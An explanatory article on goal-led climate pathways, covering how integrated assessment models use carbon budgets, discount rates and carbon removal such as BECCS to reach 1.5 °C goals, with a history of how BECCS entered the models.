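# Net-zero and 1.5 °C climate pathways as a warning for plans that work back from a goal

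## What are goal-led climate pathways?

A climate pathway is a modelled course of emissions, energy use and land use over several decades, usually to 2050 or 2100. In a goal-led pathway, modellers first choose a goal, for example limiting global warming in 2100 to 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels. They then work out what would have to happen to meet it, such as how fast coal use must fall, how many solar panels must be installed and how much carbon dioxide (CO2) must be removed from the air. The familiar 2050 date for net zero emissions comes from such pathways.

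### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and events can prove it wrong. In September 2026, for example, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) forecast that the world would pass 1.5 °C of warming within a few years, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *UNEP 1.5°C warming threshold to be exceeded within the next few years* (2026). A scenario describes what would happen if certain conditions held, and its authors need not expect those conditions to hold.

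Energy and climate modellers use two kinds of scenario. In an exploratory scenario, they fix the starting conditions, such as laws and prices, and compute where those lead. In a goal-led scenario, also called normative, they fix a desired end state and work back from it. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy data and advises governments, publishes both kinds side by side. In its *World Energy Outlook* for 2025, the agency sorted its scenarios under these two headings and said that none of them is a forecast.

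Two of the IEA's 2025 scenarios are exploratory. The IEA based the Current Policies Scenario on laws and measures already in place and assumed that new technologies spread rather slowly. For the Stated Policies Scenario, it added policies that governments have formally proposed and lowered the barriers to new technology, but did not assume that governments reach their aspirational targets. Two more are normative, meaning that they work back from a goal. The goal of the Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario is an energy system with net-zero CO2 emissions by mid-century. The goal of the ACCESS scenario is electricity and clean cooking for everyone, so a goal-led scenario need not be about climate.

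| IEA scenario (2025) | What the IEA fixed | Total energy demand to 2035 | Oil demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Policies | Policies already in force | Up about 15% | Still growing, to 113 million barrels a day in 2050 |
| Stated Policies | Those, plus formal proposals | Up about 8% | Levels off around 2030 at 102 million barrels a day, then slowly declines |
| Net Zero by 2050 | Net zero energy-related CO2 in 2050 | Falls | Falls |

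People in all three scenarios want similar amounts of heat, light and travel. The differences come from what the IEA assumed at the start. In the first two rows, it assumed certain policies and calculated where oil demand would go. In the last row, it assumed that net emissions reach zero and worked out what would have to change to get there. A reader can easily miss this difference because both kinds of results appear in the same sort of chart, with the same years along the bottom.

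A scenario can also start from promises. The IEA used to publish an Announced Pledges Scenario, which modelled a future where governments meet their main energy and climate targets in full and on time, but left it out of the 2025 World Energy Outlook. Such a scenario shows where governments' promises would lead, but doesn't predict whether they will keep them.

### The Paris goal and the people who model it

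Most goal-led climate pathways take their goal from the 2015 Paris Agreement, which commits countries to keep global warming "well below 2 °C" above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C. Hindustan Times' *Emissions didn't spike in 2025* (2026) compares that commitment with UNEP's latest projections. UNEP projects that warming will reach 2.8 °C this century if current policies continue, 2.6 °C if countries carry out their pledges and keep up similar efforts, and about 2.1 °C if they also meet their additional net-zero targets. These projections are exploratory, meaning they start from policies and pledges and estimate the resulting warming, whereas a Paris pathway works back from a temperature limit.

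The 1.5 °C limit refers to warming averaged over several decades. In 2024 global warming exceeded 1.5 °C for a whole year for the first time, but that alone did not breach the goal.

The goal in a goal-led pathway depends partly on the judgement of the people who build it, because they have to turn the Paris Agreement's wording, such as "well below 2 °C", into numbers. *Paris-consistent CDR scenarios* (Gidden, Portugal-Pereira and colleagues, 2026) counts a scenario as compatible with the agreement if its median peak warming is between 1.6 °C and 1.8 °C and it has at least an even chance of being at 1.5 °C by the end of the century. That reading is defensible, but a stricter one, with a lower peak or better odds, would require faster emissions cuts and exclude some of the pathways that the paper includes.

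The people who build these pathways mostly work in a few research institutes, including the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria and the National Institute for Environmental Studies in Japan. Each team maintains its own integrated assessment model (IAM), a computer model that links the economy, energy, land and climate, and typically uses it to find a low-cost route to the goal. Eight teams with global models and five with models of single countries or regions supplied the scenarios that Gidden and colleagues compared.

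The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that periodically reviews climate research, assesses pathways that modelling teams publish and deposit in shared databases. It does not run these models itself. Gidden and colleagues call such a collection "unstructured" because it holds whatever the teams happened to produce for their own studies. They had used it themselves for an earlier assessment, which covered 540 scenarios that met the Paris temperature goal. If nine in ten of those scenarios contain some technology, that share reflects how often modellers included it and found it worth using, and is very weak evidence of how likely anyone is to build it. For their 2026 work, Gidden and colleagues instead asked the eight global teams to run the same three scenarios under common instructions. This produced only 24 scenarios, but readers can properly compare them.

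The IEA builds its own scenarios separately, and they focus on energy. The "net zero" in the title of its best-known scenario refers to CO2 from energy. The scenario largely leaves out farming and forests, which make up a good part of an integrated assessment model (IAM).

### Carbon budgets and net zero

Climate pathways depend on the fact that the warming effect of CO2 accumulates. Within a few decades, plants, soils and the sea absorb roughly half of the CO2 people emit, but much of the rest stays in the air for centuries or longer. This year's emissions therefore add to the warming from last year's, and from those of 1950. Methane, the second most important greenhouse gas from human activity, breaks down in about a decade, so steady methane emissions keep warming roughly level, while steady CO2 emissions increase it year after year.

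To a good approximation the warming from CO2 is proportional to the total that people have ever emitted. UNEP's Emissions Gap Report for 2026 contains the figures for working out the proportion. Its executive summary, which a climate blog reprinted as Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts five years of emissions at current levels at around 200 billion tonnes of CO2 and the resulting rise in peak warming at around 0.1 °C. The sum goes like this:

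- 200 billion tonnes over five years is 40 billion tonnes a year.
- 0.1 °C for 200 billion tonnes is 0.05 °C for every 100 billion.
- At 40 billion tonnes a year, that makes about 0.02 °C of extra warming for each year in which emissions stay where they are.

Both of UNEP's figures are rounded, so the result is good to about one digit. (The same summary gives total greenhouse gas emissions of 58.4 billion tonnes for 2025. That larger number includes methane and other gases, converted into the amount of CO2 with a comparable effect.)

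The proportion between warming and cumulative CO2 emissions gives a carbon budget, the total CO2 that the world can still emit for a given chance of staying below a given temperature. The budget is the temperature limit minus the warming so far and an allowance for other gases, divided by the warming per tonne of CO2. If 0.1 °C remains after those subtractions, the budget is 200 billion tonnes, which would last five years at today's rate. If emissions instead fell in a straight line to zero, starting now, it would last ten years, because average emissions would be half today's rate. Every year of flat emissions uses up 40 billion tonnes, so emissions must then fall faster to stay within the budget.

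The "given chance" matters because nobody knows exactly how much warming each tonne emitted causes. A planner who wants a two-in-three chance of staying under the limit must allow for the climate being more sensitive than the middle estimate, and so has a smaller budget than one who accepts even odds. A temperature quoted for a pathway therefore means little without its odds. For the lowest pathway in its 2026 report, UNEP gives a 66 per cent chance of keeping peak warming to 1.7–1.8 °C, but only about a 50 per cent chance of being back at 1.5 °C in 2100.

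If warming follows the running total of CO2 emissions, it should stop when that total stops growing. This happens at net zero, when removals balance the CO2 people still emit. After emissions end, the sea and land keep absorbing CO2, which cools the surface. The deep ocean, still warming in response to past emissions, takes up less and less heat, which warms the surface. These two effects roughly cancel, but changes in methane and other gases can still raise or lower the temperature.

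The scenarios of Gidden and colleagues clearly follow this pattern. In those designed for the highest possible ambition, temperature peaks around 2050, when CO2 emissions reach net zero. Most of those that assume only current targets and pledges never reach net zero CO2, and temperatures would still be rising slowly after 2100. These results don't independently prove the physics, because it is already built into the climate component that converts emissions into temperatures. But the pattern does explain why a temperature goal translates so readily into a date for net zero.

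Substantial emissions also remain at net zero. In the highest-ambition scenarios, the world removes 7.1 to 13.3 billion tonnes of CO2 a year at that point to offset emissions that are hard to eliminate in the models, from sources such as farming, heavy industry, aviation and shipping. The middle of that range is about a quarter of current global emissions.

### Taking carbon dioxide back out

Carbon dioxide removal (CDR) means taking CO2 out of the air and storing it durably. Researchers call the established methods "conventional" and all newer ones "novel". Most of the CO2 removed by conventional methods goes into forests, where growing trees take it up and hold the carbon in wood and soil. Two novel methods matter most for the pathways.

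Bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) uses plants to take CO2 from the air. Farmers or foresters grow the plants, a power station or factory burns them or turns them into fuel, and equipment there captures the CO2 for burial deep underground. In direct air carbon capture and storage (DACCS), fans pull air across a chemical that binds CO2. The operator then separates the gas from the chemical, usually with heat, and pumps it underground.

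Recent models also include other novel methods. In enhanced weathering, people spread crushed rock that reacts with CO2 dissolved in rainwater. Biochar is charcoal made from plant matter, and it decays slowly in soil. Some ocean-based methods make seawater more alkaline so that it takes up more CO2.

Carbon capture and storage (CCS) catches CO2 at a power station or factory before it escapes and stores it underground. Whether this counts as removal depends on where the carbon came from. A coal plant with CCS burns carbon dug from the ground and puts it back, so at best it adds none to the air. A plant that burns wood with CCS buries carbon that the trees took from the air a few years or decades before. This leaves less carbon in the air, provided that the trees grow back and that growing, hauling and processing the wood released less than the plant buried. Tables of results may list both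 as "CCS", although only the second can undo past emissions.

Once removals exceed remaining emissions, the world has net-negative emissions. The running total of emissions then shrinks, and temperature should slowly fall. Modellers can therefore let a pathway pass its temperature limit for a time and come back below it later, which they call overshoot. *Limiting Overshoot*, from Britain's Tyndall Centre for climate research, defines it as temporarily exceeding 1.5 °C, then returning through emission cuts and carbon removal. By this definition, a pathway that passes 1.5 °C and stays above it does not count as overshoot.

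The IPCC labelled its most ambitious pathways "no or limited overshoot", which allowed warming to exceed 1.5 °C temporarily by about 0.1 °C. By the calculation above, 0.1 °C corresponds to five years of present emissions. A pathway could therefore exceed its carbon budget by some 200 billion tonnes of CO2 and still carry the label, as long as the excess was later removed. PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), from the Dutch environmental assessment agency, gives a matching figure for removal: reversing each 0.1 °C of overshoot would require removing and permanently storing about five years' worth of current annual CO2 emissions.

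UNEP concluded in October 2026 that keeping to even a limited overshoot is out of reach, as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reported. The lowest peak in the updated scenarios is around 1.7 °C at 50% probability, according to *10 Years after the Paris Agreement* (2026), a paper from JPI Climate, a European network of climate research funders. It also finds that the scenarios that return to 1.5 °C by 2100 rely on substantial carbon dioxide removal (CDR) and net-negative emissions in the second half of the century. By PBL's rule, lowering the temperature by 0.2 °C would take about 400 billion tonnes of net removal, equal to ten years of today's emissions. Deeper methane cuts could reduce that amount.

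If modellers fix 1.5 °C in 2100 as the goal, a pathway will reach it whenever the model can find any route, and pathways differ in what has to go right along the way. IAM scenarios are estimates that fit a set of assumptions about population, economic growth, the cost of technologies and the availability of new ones, and Gidden and colleagues say they are not designed to be predictions. If a model includes BECCS at a certain price, its pathways can use BECCS, whether or not anyone has yet built plants on that scale. Finding a route shows that the goal does not contradict the model's assumptions, and modellers also learn something when they find none. But governments have set targets by these pathways, and some plans for making advanced AI safe also work back from a goal through techniques that nobody has yet shown to work. For both, it matters what reaching the goal on paper shows beyond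 consistency with the assumptions.

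## How does a model find a route to a temperature goal?

To find a route to a temperature goal, a modeller gives an integrated assessment model a description of the world economy, a list of technologies with their costs, and a limit on emissions. The model then searches for the cheapest way to stay within that limit over the century. The amount of carbon removal in the result depends heavily on how the modeller compares costs in different decades and specifies the limit.

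### From assumptions to a pathway

Modellers first assume how population and income will grow in each region, and from that they estimate how much travel, heating, steel and food people will want. For each technology that could meet this demand, they then specify what it costs to build and run, how efficient it is, how long a plant lasts and how quickly the cost falls with experience. They also limit how fast each technology can grow, because otherwise the cheapest solution might replace every coal plant in a single year.

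*The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions* (Emmerling, Drouet and colleagues, 2019) lists the inputs chosen for carbon removal in WITCH, a global model that economists in Milan use. A plant that filters a million tonnes of CO2 a year from the air costs $1.6 billion to build and lasts 20 years. The paper converts this to $185 a tonne, and adds $90 a tonne for running the plant. Building costs fall by 1% a year, and further as companies gain experience with carbon capture. The world can add up to a thousand such plants a year, enough to capture another billion tonnes annually. BECCS (burning plant matter for energy and burying the CO2) can expand by up to 7.5% a year, which would double it about every ten years. The modellers have to choose such numbers because nobody can look them up for 2060.

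Four lines are enough to state the problem in simplified form:

- Minimise the sum, over every year t, of C(t) / (1 + r)^t
- while E(2025) + E(2026) + … + E(2100) ≤ B
- and, in every year, energy supplied ≥ D(t)
- and, for every technology, x(t + 1) ≤ (1 + g) · x(t) + s

C(t) is what the world spends on energy and emission cuts in year t, and r is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the model shrinks future costs. E(t) is net CO2 emissions, B is the carbon budget and D(t) is energy demand. In the last line, x(t) is the installed amount of a technology, g is its maximum growth rate, and s is the small amount that builders can add when none is installed yet. A real model repeats these lines for many regions and technologies, and adds land, food and trade. The solver, a general-purpose program for this kind of problem, adjusts all the amounts until no change would lower the total cost.

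The second line matters most for carbon removal. In a model without removal, E(t) never goes below zero, so total emissions can never fall and must never exceed B. If the list of technologies includes removal, E(t) can be negative, so the total can exceed B for decades as long as negative emissions later bring it back down.

*A deep dive into the modelling assumptions for biomass with carbon capture* (Butnar, Li and colleagues, 2020) compared six leading IAMs. Three optimise energy use over the whole period, so costs in 2080 affect the investment they set for 2030. The other three solve one period before moving to the next. With models of this second kind, modellers have to spread the budget over the years themselves by some rule of thumb, according to *A new scenario logic for the Paris Agreement long-term temperature goal* (Rogelj, Huppmann and colleagues). The usual rule comes from the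 theory of cost minimisation, so discounting affects these models as well.

The model produces a pathway showing how much of each technology the world builds in each region and period, the resulting emissions, and a carbon price. This price is the cost of cutting one more tonne of emissions in a given year. It need not be a tax that any government plans to charge.

### Why the cheapest route removes carbon late

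Suppose a planner can either cut a tonne of CO2 in 2025 for $50 or remove a tonne from the air 55 years later, in 2080, for $200. Both have the same effect on the carbon budget, so only the discounted cost matters.

- At a discount rate of 5%, the removal costs 200 / 1.05^55, or about $14 in 2025 terms. It beats the $50 cut.
- At 2%, it costs 200 / 1.02^55, or about $67. The $50 cut wins.

The options tie at a rate of about 2.5%. At 5%, waiting would still win if removal in 2080 cost $700 a tonne.

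This comparison omits two things a cautious planner would care about. A tonne emitted in 2025 warms the planet for 55 years before anyone removes it, and cost-minimising models usually put no price on the resulting damage. The comparison also assumes that the removal will work. If it doesn't, it may well fail for most of the tonnes at once, when it is too late to make the 2025 cuts.

The same comparison, made between every pair of years, fixes the shape of the whole pathway. In the cheapest plan, moving a tonne of cuts from one year to another cannot save money. The discounted cost of the last tonne cut must therefore be the same in every year, which means that the undiscounted cost has to rise at the discount rate:

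p(t) = p(0) · e^(rt)

Here p(t) is the carbon price in year t. Economists call this the Hotelling rule, after Harold Hotelling's 1931 work on exhaustible resources such as mines. A carbon budget is like a mine because each tonne can be used only once.

Emmerling and colleagues worked out what this implies in a model simple enough to solve by hand. They assumed that once the world has cut a share a of its emissions, cutting the next tonne costs γ · a^β, so costs rise as cuts deepen. They also assumed that the same curve continues beyond 100%, where cuts become removal. Emissions then reach zero when the carbon price equals γ, and go negative as the price keeps rising. With a high discount rate, the price starts low and climbs steeply. Companies cut little in the early decades, the carbon budget runs out, and very high prices late in the century lead to large removals.

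To put numbers on this, they ran WITCH with seven carbon budgets, eight discount rates from 1% to 8%, and three sets of removal technologies. The table gives their results for a budget of 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 between 2011 and 2100, with both BECCS and direct air capture available. (The world has already emitted more than half of that amount.)

| | Discount rate 5% | Discount rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
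| Carbon price in 2020, per tonne | $21 | $55 |
| Carbon price in 2100, per tonne | $1,093 | $289 |
| Year of net zero CO2 | 2072 | 2079 |
| Net-negative emissions as a share of the budget | 46% | 16% |

With a 5% discount rate, the world emits 1,460 billion tonnes of CO₂ before net zero and later removes 460 billion. Every 100 billion tonnes causes roughly 0.05 °C of warming, so the excess adds about 0.23 °C to peak warming. With a 2% rate, it adds about 0.08 °C.

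The lower discount rate, 2%, gives the later net-zero date because emissions fall earlier, so the carbon budget lasts longer and the world has less CO2 to remove afterwards. A pathway with an earlier net-zero date is therefore not always more cautious.

The discount rate has a large effect on overshoot only if the model can use carbon removal technologies later. In the WITCH runs without them, each extra percentage point on the discount rate raised the overshoot of the carbon budget by 1.6 percentage points. The increase was 5.7 points with BECCS alone and 11.7 points with both BECCS and direct air capture. The discount rate also affects how the cost of climate policy is split between generations. At 5%, the policy costs the generation of 2080–2110 about four times as large a share of its income as it costs the generation of 2020–2050. At 2–3%, the two shares are about equal.

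These figures come from one model, but published pathways from other models follow a similar pattern. Emmerling and colleagues examined scenarios from five IAMs in a shared database. In those with a budget of around 400 billion tonnes, in line with 1.5 °C, net-negative emissions averaged 91% of the budget. On average, then, emissions reached nearly twice the budget before the excess was removed. The hand-solved model gives roughly the same result at a discount rate of about 5%, which Butnar and colleagues describe as the usual rate in IAMs.

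Whether 5% is too high depends on what the rate is for. It is close to market interest rates and to what a company that builds a wind farm has to pay its investors. A model that left this out would wrongly predict what companies build. Emmerling and colleagues argue that a century-long pathway is mainly a choice between generations, for which surveys of economists suggest 2–3%. The standard formula for such a rate is r = δ + ηg, where δ measures how much less people care about the future simply because it is later, g is the growth of consumption, and η reflects how much less an extra dollar means to richer people. With WITCH's normal settings, this gives 1% + 1.5 × 1.6%, or 3.4%. IAMs use a single rate for both purposes, so a modeller who lowers it to be fairer to later generations also makes borrowing cheaper in the model. This makes wind, solar and nuclear power look cheaper than they are,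 because most of their cost falls at the start. That is a good objection to simply setting the rate at 2%, but it doesn't justify letting a market rate determine how much CO2 later generations must remove.

### Why BECCS is so valuable in the models

In *Modeling meets science and technology*, Tavoni and Socolow (2013) describe carbon removal as the only kind of climate action that can significantly reduce the carbon already in the air. For years, almost the only large-scale forms of it in the models were bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) and planting forests.

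In a model, a BECCS plant supplies electricity, liquid fuel or hydrogen, and it also earns the carbon price for every tonne it buries. Butnar and colleagues cite an estimate that BECCS will cost $100–200 a tonne in 2050. If the carbon price in the WITCH run at 5% rose at a constant percentage rate from $21 in 2020 to $1,093 in 2100, it would pass $100 soon after 2050 and $200 in the mid-2060s. These dates are rough, because the cost and the price come from different studies. Once the carbon price is above the cost of removal, each extra tonne removed by BECCS lowers the total bill, so the solver adds more until it reaches a limit on land, plant matter or growth.

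That removal is most useful where emissions are hardest to cut. If BECCS offsets emissions from aircraft or cement works, the model can delay or avoid expensive changes in those industries. It can also keep coal and gas plants running for longer, which saves the cost of closing them early. BECCS can therefore allow a model to meet very strict goals for which it would otherwise have no solution.

However, part of its value comes from what modellers leave out or restrict. *From Zero to Hero?* (2019), a review of carbon removal in IAMs, found that almost all the removal in the 1.5 °C scenarios of the time came from BECCS and forests, and that few studies included direct air capture. When modellers add a competing method, the models usually use less BECCS, though total removal can still grow. Direct air capture with storage has since become more common, appearing in 23 out of 24 of the scenarios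 that Gidden and colleagues gathered for their 2026 assessment, compared with about a quarter of the 540 in their first.

Modellers also cap the share of wind and solar power on the grid, because wind and solar output doesn't always match demand. Models with tighter caps use more BECCS. If modellers underestimate what batteries can do, a pathway may include more BECCS than it needs.

All six models that Butnar and colleagues reviewed treat bioenergy as carbon neutral, which assumes that new plants reabsorb all the CO2 released by burning the old ones. For forest wood, that reabsorption can take anywhere from no time to hundreds of years. The models also assume that governments will license storage sites, that local people will accept them and that enough skilled workers will be available. Later research on the physical limits of removal has tested some of these assumptions, but each assumption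 makes BECCS look cheaper or easier in a model than it would be in practice.

### When the solver finds no answer

Sometimes no combination of technologies satisfies every limit at once. The solver then stops without a pathway, and modellers call the run infeasible.

Suppose BECCS starts at 0.1 billion tonnes of CO2 a year and can grow by at most 7.5% a year, the limit in WITCH. After 50 years it captures 3.7 billion tonnes a year and has captured about 48 billion in total. If the goal requires 200 billion tonnes of removal in that time, and nothing else can supply it, the problem has no solution. If the modeller raises the limit to 12%, the total reaches 240 billion tonnes and the goal becomes feasible. Only the modeller's assumption about growth differs between the two runs.

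"Infeasible" therefore means out of reach under a particular set of inputs. Rogelj and colleagues tried several caps on CCS in MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM, a model from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), with middle-of-the-road assumptions about economic growth and energy use. Every run that ruled out CCS failed. Butnar and colleagues mention another team that adapted the same model to a world that needs far less energy and found a route to 1.5 °C without CCS. So a failed run can mean that the goal is impossible, or only that the modeller assumed people would keep using a lot of energy.

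A model's solution is not necessarily realistic. Some of the pathways in the IPCC's 2014 assessment count as solutions even though they reach their goal only at carbon prices of tens or even hundreds of thousands of dollars a tonne.

An infeasible run produces no emissions curve and no cost, so there is nothing to enter in a database or to average. Suppose ten teams look for a route to a strict goal without CCS. Four find one, at costs of 2%, 3%, 3% and 4% of world income, and six find none. The average published cost is 3%. Each of the six missing entries means "more than this model allows", not zero or 3%. The average describes only the four most optimistic models, so a reader who sees nothing else will think the task is easier than most of the teams found it.

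The IPCC's 2014 assessment compared the cost of meeting strict temperature goals with and without carbon capture and storage (CCS). Many models could not reach the strictest goals without CCS, so the estimate of the extra cost of going without it came only from the models that could.

The share of runs that fail varies from study to study, and careful authors report it. Four of Emmerling and colleagues' 168 runs were infeasible, and their statistical analysis covers the remaining 164. The failures weren't random, since all four combined the highest or lowest discount rate with a ban on direct air capture. Rogelj and colleagues mark failed combinations "NA" in their chart. Failures usually disappear later, when someone collects pathways from many studies. *From Zero to Hero?* started from the 177 scenarios behind the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 °C and kept the 90 that ended the century at or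 below that level. This is a sensible way to learn what successful pathways have in common, but the count of 90 doesn't show how many other attempts failed, so it isn't evidence that the goal is easy to reach.

### Goals for 2100 and goals for the peak

Rogelj and colleagues found that most published scenarios applied their limit to the end of the century, either directly or through a budget for the whole century. The solver can then choose any route in between. Because discounting makes late carbon removal cheap, the least costly route nearly always passes the limit and comes back, so breaking the limit for several decades appears to be the best way to keep to it.

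*The role of negative carbon emissions in reaching the Paris climate targets* (Johansson, Azar and colleagues, 2020) found in two different IAMs that the amount of net-negative emissions depends largely on how the modeller builds the target into the model. A result that 1.5 °C "requires" hundreds of billions of tonnes of net removal may therefore depend on whether the modeller applied the temperature limit to peak warming or to warming in 2100.

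Rogelj and colleagues proposed setting the peak directly. In their design, the modeller makes three choices before the solver starts:

1. The year in which the world reaches net zero CO2. They tried 2050, 2060 and 2070.
2. The total CO2 emitted up to that year. They set it through average emissions from 2021 onwards, at levels from about 11 to 37 billion tonnes a year. An average of 15 billion tonnes until 2050 allows around 450 billion in total.
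3. What happens afterwards. Net emissions can stay at zero or fall as far as minus 11 billion tonnes a year.

The date of net zero and the total emitted by then largely determine peak warming, and the discount rate has little influence on it. Net removal after that date can't raise the peak, but it determines how quickly temperatures fall. Removing a net 11 billion tonnes a year, equal to more than a quarter of present emissions, would cool the world by only about 0.05 °C per decade.

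The change also makes the choice about overshoot visible. In a scenario with a 2100 target, overshoot is a by-product of the discount rate, where few readers will think to look for it. In the new design, someone has to state how much warming and net removal to allow, so others can object. *How to avoid 'unfair and risky' climate change scenarios*, a Carbon Brief guest post by the team behind the study, says that relying on massive removal late in the century is widely seen as very risky, and that temporarily exceeding the Paris limits may not fit the text of the agreement.

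Even with the redesign, most scenarios need some removal just to reach net zero. Rogelj and colleagues also found that very different energy systems can produce the same net result. Across several ways of removing a net 4 billion tonnes a year, the use of CCS varied by a factor of five, and the use of bioenergy ranged from levels that raise serious concerns about food and water to levels where such concerns are limited. A cap on peak warming can also be infeasible. Under their assumptions, the lowest peak the model reached was about 1.6 °C.

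In a statement from IIASA (2019), Joeri Rogelj, the study's lead author, said that once the world is carbon neutral, yearly energy investment is roughly what it would have been without any climate policy. The extra spending falls in the next few decades. A 2100 target obscures this because it allows the modeller's discount rate to shift much of the effort to future generations, who have no say in it.

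### Explorations, not predictions

Modellers usually answer critics of these pathways as Gidden and colleagues do, by pointing out that the pathways aren't predictions. On this view, a pathway is a conditional statement that if certain assumptions hold, this is the cheapest way to reach the goal. The statement can be correct even if nobody follows the pathway or the assumptions turn out to be false.

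This is a good defence of some uses of the models, especially comparisons between runs. Emmerling and colleagues changed little besides the discount rate and learned how strongly pathways depend on it. That finding would hold even if nobody ever built a large direct-air-capture plant. Similarly, Rogelj and colleagues call their exact investment figures illustrative, since they come from one model, and consider the relative changes more reliable. A forecast can't replace these comparisons, and a planner who only extrapolated present trends would never learn what a 1.5 °C world might need.

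But a conditional statement is less useful when its conditions are hard to find and check, as some of these are. Butnar and colleagues searched the published documents of their six models for the information an outsider would need to judge the BECCS assumptions. They found good information on costs and competition for land, but very little on CO2 pipelines. Only one model's documents included the assumed length of the pipes, and none included how fast companies could build them. The documents also had little information on public acceptance and regulation.

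Modellers sometimes claim more than this defence allows. Gidden and colleagues say that scenarios are not predictions, but in the same explanation they say that comparing many scenarios highlights which strategies are most feasible. That claim about the world holds only if the limits in the models are realistic. Gidden and colleagues checked their 2026 scenarios against published estimates of how fast new technologies can grow, but earlier scenarios often lacked such a check. According to *From Zero to Hero?*, most of the scenarios behind the IPCC's 2018 report minimised cost without considering realistic rates of scaling up carbon removal.

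The IPCC's 2014 assessment said that models can't determine in any absolute sense whether a goal is feasible, since some models reach it and others don't. The same caution applies to each technology in a pathway. If a modeller caps BECCS growth at 7.5% a year and the pathway reaches that cap, that doesn't show BECCS can grow so fast, because the cap was an input.

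## How did large-scale carbon removal enter the 1.5 °C pathways?

Around 2000, a few researchers proposed burning plant matter for energy and burying the CO2, as insurance in case the climate proved more sensitive than expected. Within fifteen years the technique, known as BECCS, was a regular part of modelled plans to limit warming, because few models could reach the lowest targets without it. In 2015, governments adopted a goal lower than those targets.

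### Insurance against bad news

In 2000 Kenneth Möllersten, a doctoral student in Stockholm, was studying whether Swedish paper mills could earn money from the emissions trading planned under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Engineers were already working on capturing CO2 from fossil fuels. Möllersten realised that a mill that burned plant matter and captured the CO2 would have negative emissions, and thought someone should pay the mill for them.

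Carbon Brief's *Timeline* uses interviews to reconstruct what happened next. In April 2001, Michael Obersteiner of IIASA heard Möllersten present his work at a conference in Cambridge. Obersteiner was annoyed that 450 parts per million (ppm) of CO2 in the air had become the accepted climate target only because the models of the day could not reach a lower level. The air held about 280 ppm before industrialisation and about 370 ppm in 2001. Negative emissions offered a way to get below 450 ppm, and the two men wrote a paper in two weeks.

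In *Managing Climate Risk*, published in *Science* in 2001, Obersteiner, Azar and colleagues argued against aiming for a single fixed concentration of greenhouse gases, because nobody can know in advance which level is safe. They wanted governments to adjust their policies as evidence arrived, and to have "backstop" technologies available in case of severe damage. Forests could remove some CO2, but they need land, eventually stop absorbing more, and may not hold their carbon permanently. Bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) could supply energy and store the carbon underground.

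They illustrated the potential of BECCS by applying it to existing scenarios of a world without climate policy. It could cut emissions over the century by more than 500 billion tonnes of carbon, over 35% of the total. That is more than 1,800 billion tonnes of CO2 (a tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of CO2), or about 45 years of emissions at today's rate. In a 2002 follow-up, *Biomass Energy, Carbon Removal and Permanent Sequestration*, Obersteiner, Azar and colleagues called BECCS a "real option", a term from finance for the ability to do something later without being obliged to.

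Suppose scientists estimate that the world can emit another 600 billion tonnes of CO2 and stay within its limit, and engineers think bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) could later remove 200 billion. One planner treats BECCS as an option, limiting emissions to 600 billion tonnes and keeping BECCS in reserve, while another makes it part of the plan, allowing 800 billion tonnes and relying on BECCS to bring the total back to 600 billion.

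| What happens | BECCS in reserve | BECCS in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| BECCS works and the estimate was right | Within the limit | Within the limit |
| BECCS works, but the true budget is 400 | Within the limit, after using the reserve | 200 over |
| BECCS fails and the estimate was right | Within the limit | 200 over |
| BECCS fails and the true budget is 400 | 200 over | 400 over |

The second planner avoids the cost of cutting 200 billion tonnes early, but the world overshoots by 200 billion tonnes more in every case except the first.

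Obersteiner told Carbon Brief that others had "misused" his idea by putting BECCS into regular scenarios. He had meant that governments should plan to meet an ambitious target without BECCS and prepare it in case of bad news. He partly blames the models, which are deterministic: each run assumes one future with no surprises. The solver is given the carbon budget and the performance of every technology in advance, so it doesn't hold any technology in reserve.

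The plants, pipelines and plantations that BECCS needs would take decades to build, which also weakens its value as insurance. A Swedish modelling team led by Christian Azar, one of the paper's authors, later warned that BECCS probably could not be scaled up fast enough to prevent abrupt climate change once it threatened. BECCS would therefore be useful as a reserve only if someone paid to build part of it in advance.

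David Keith at Carnegie Mellon University had similar ideas at about the same time. In April 2001 he published what he called a "crude engineering analysis", which put the cost of cutting emissions with BECCS at about $90 per tonne of carbon, or roughly $25 per tonne of CO2. Even after inflation, that is far below the $100–200 per tonne of CO2 that later studies expected for 2050. In the same article, Keith supported modest use of plant matter, especially where it helped to restore damaged land, but he expected no environmental or social benefit from growing energy crops on a large scale.

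### Targets below 450 ppm

Modellers began to include BECCS around 2005 because they needed it to reach lower targets. Their lowest pathways levelled off at about 450 ppm of CO2, or 550 ppm of "CO2-equivalent", a measure that also counts methane and other gases. They had assumed this would keep warming below 2 °C, the limit adopted by the European Union. Newer research on climate sensitivity, the amount of warming caused by a given rise in CO2, implied that the chance of this was only 0–30%. A 50% chance required about 450 ppm of CO2-equivalent, and nobody had published a detailed pathway to that level that cut all the main gases.

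In *Stabilizing greenhouse gas concentrations at low levels*, van Vuuren, den Elzen and colleagues (2007) used IMAGE, a Dutch integrated assessment model, with a medium projection of population and income. They found pathways to 650, 550 and 450 ppm of CO2-equivalent without bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). The discounted cost of cutting emissions rose from 0.2% of world income at 650 ppm to 1.1% at 450 ppm.

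They then found that allowing BECCS, with no other change, was enough to reach 400 ppm at about the same total cost as before. They pointed out that this depended on an optimistic view of the technology, and published estimates of how much bioenergy the world could supply ranged from 100 to 800 exajoules a year. (The world now uses a little over 600 exajoules of energy a year from all sources.) Even the 450 ppm pathway, without BECCS, used 10.2 million square kilometres for energy crops in 2100, slightly more than the area of the United States, compared with 3.9 million in the projection without climate policy.

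Azar's team in Sweden was working on the same question with a model that covered only CO2. The team found that BECCS reduced costs much more at very low targets. At 350 ppm, capturing CO2 from fossil fuels cut the cost by 50%, and allowing BECCS as well raised the saving to 80%. At 450 ppm, adding BECCS raised the saving only from 40% to 42%.

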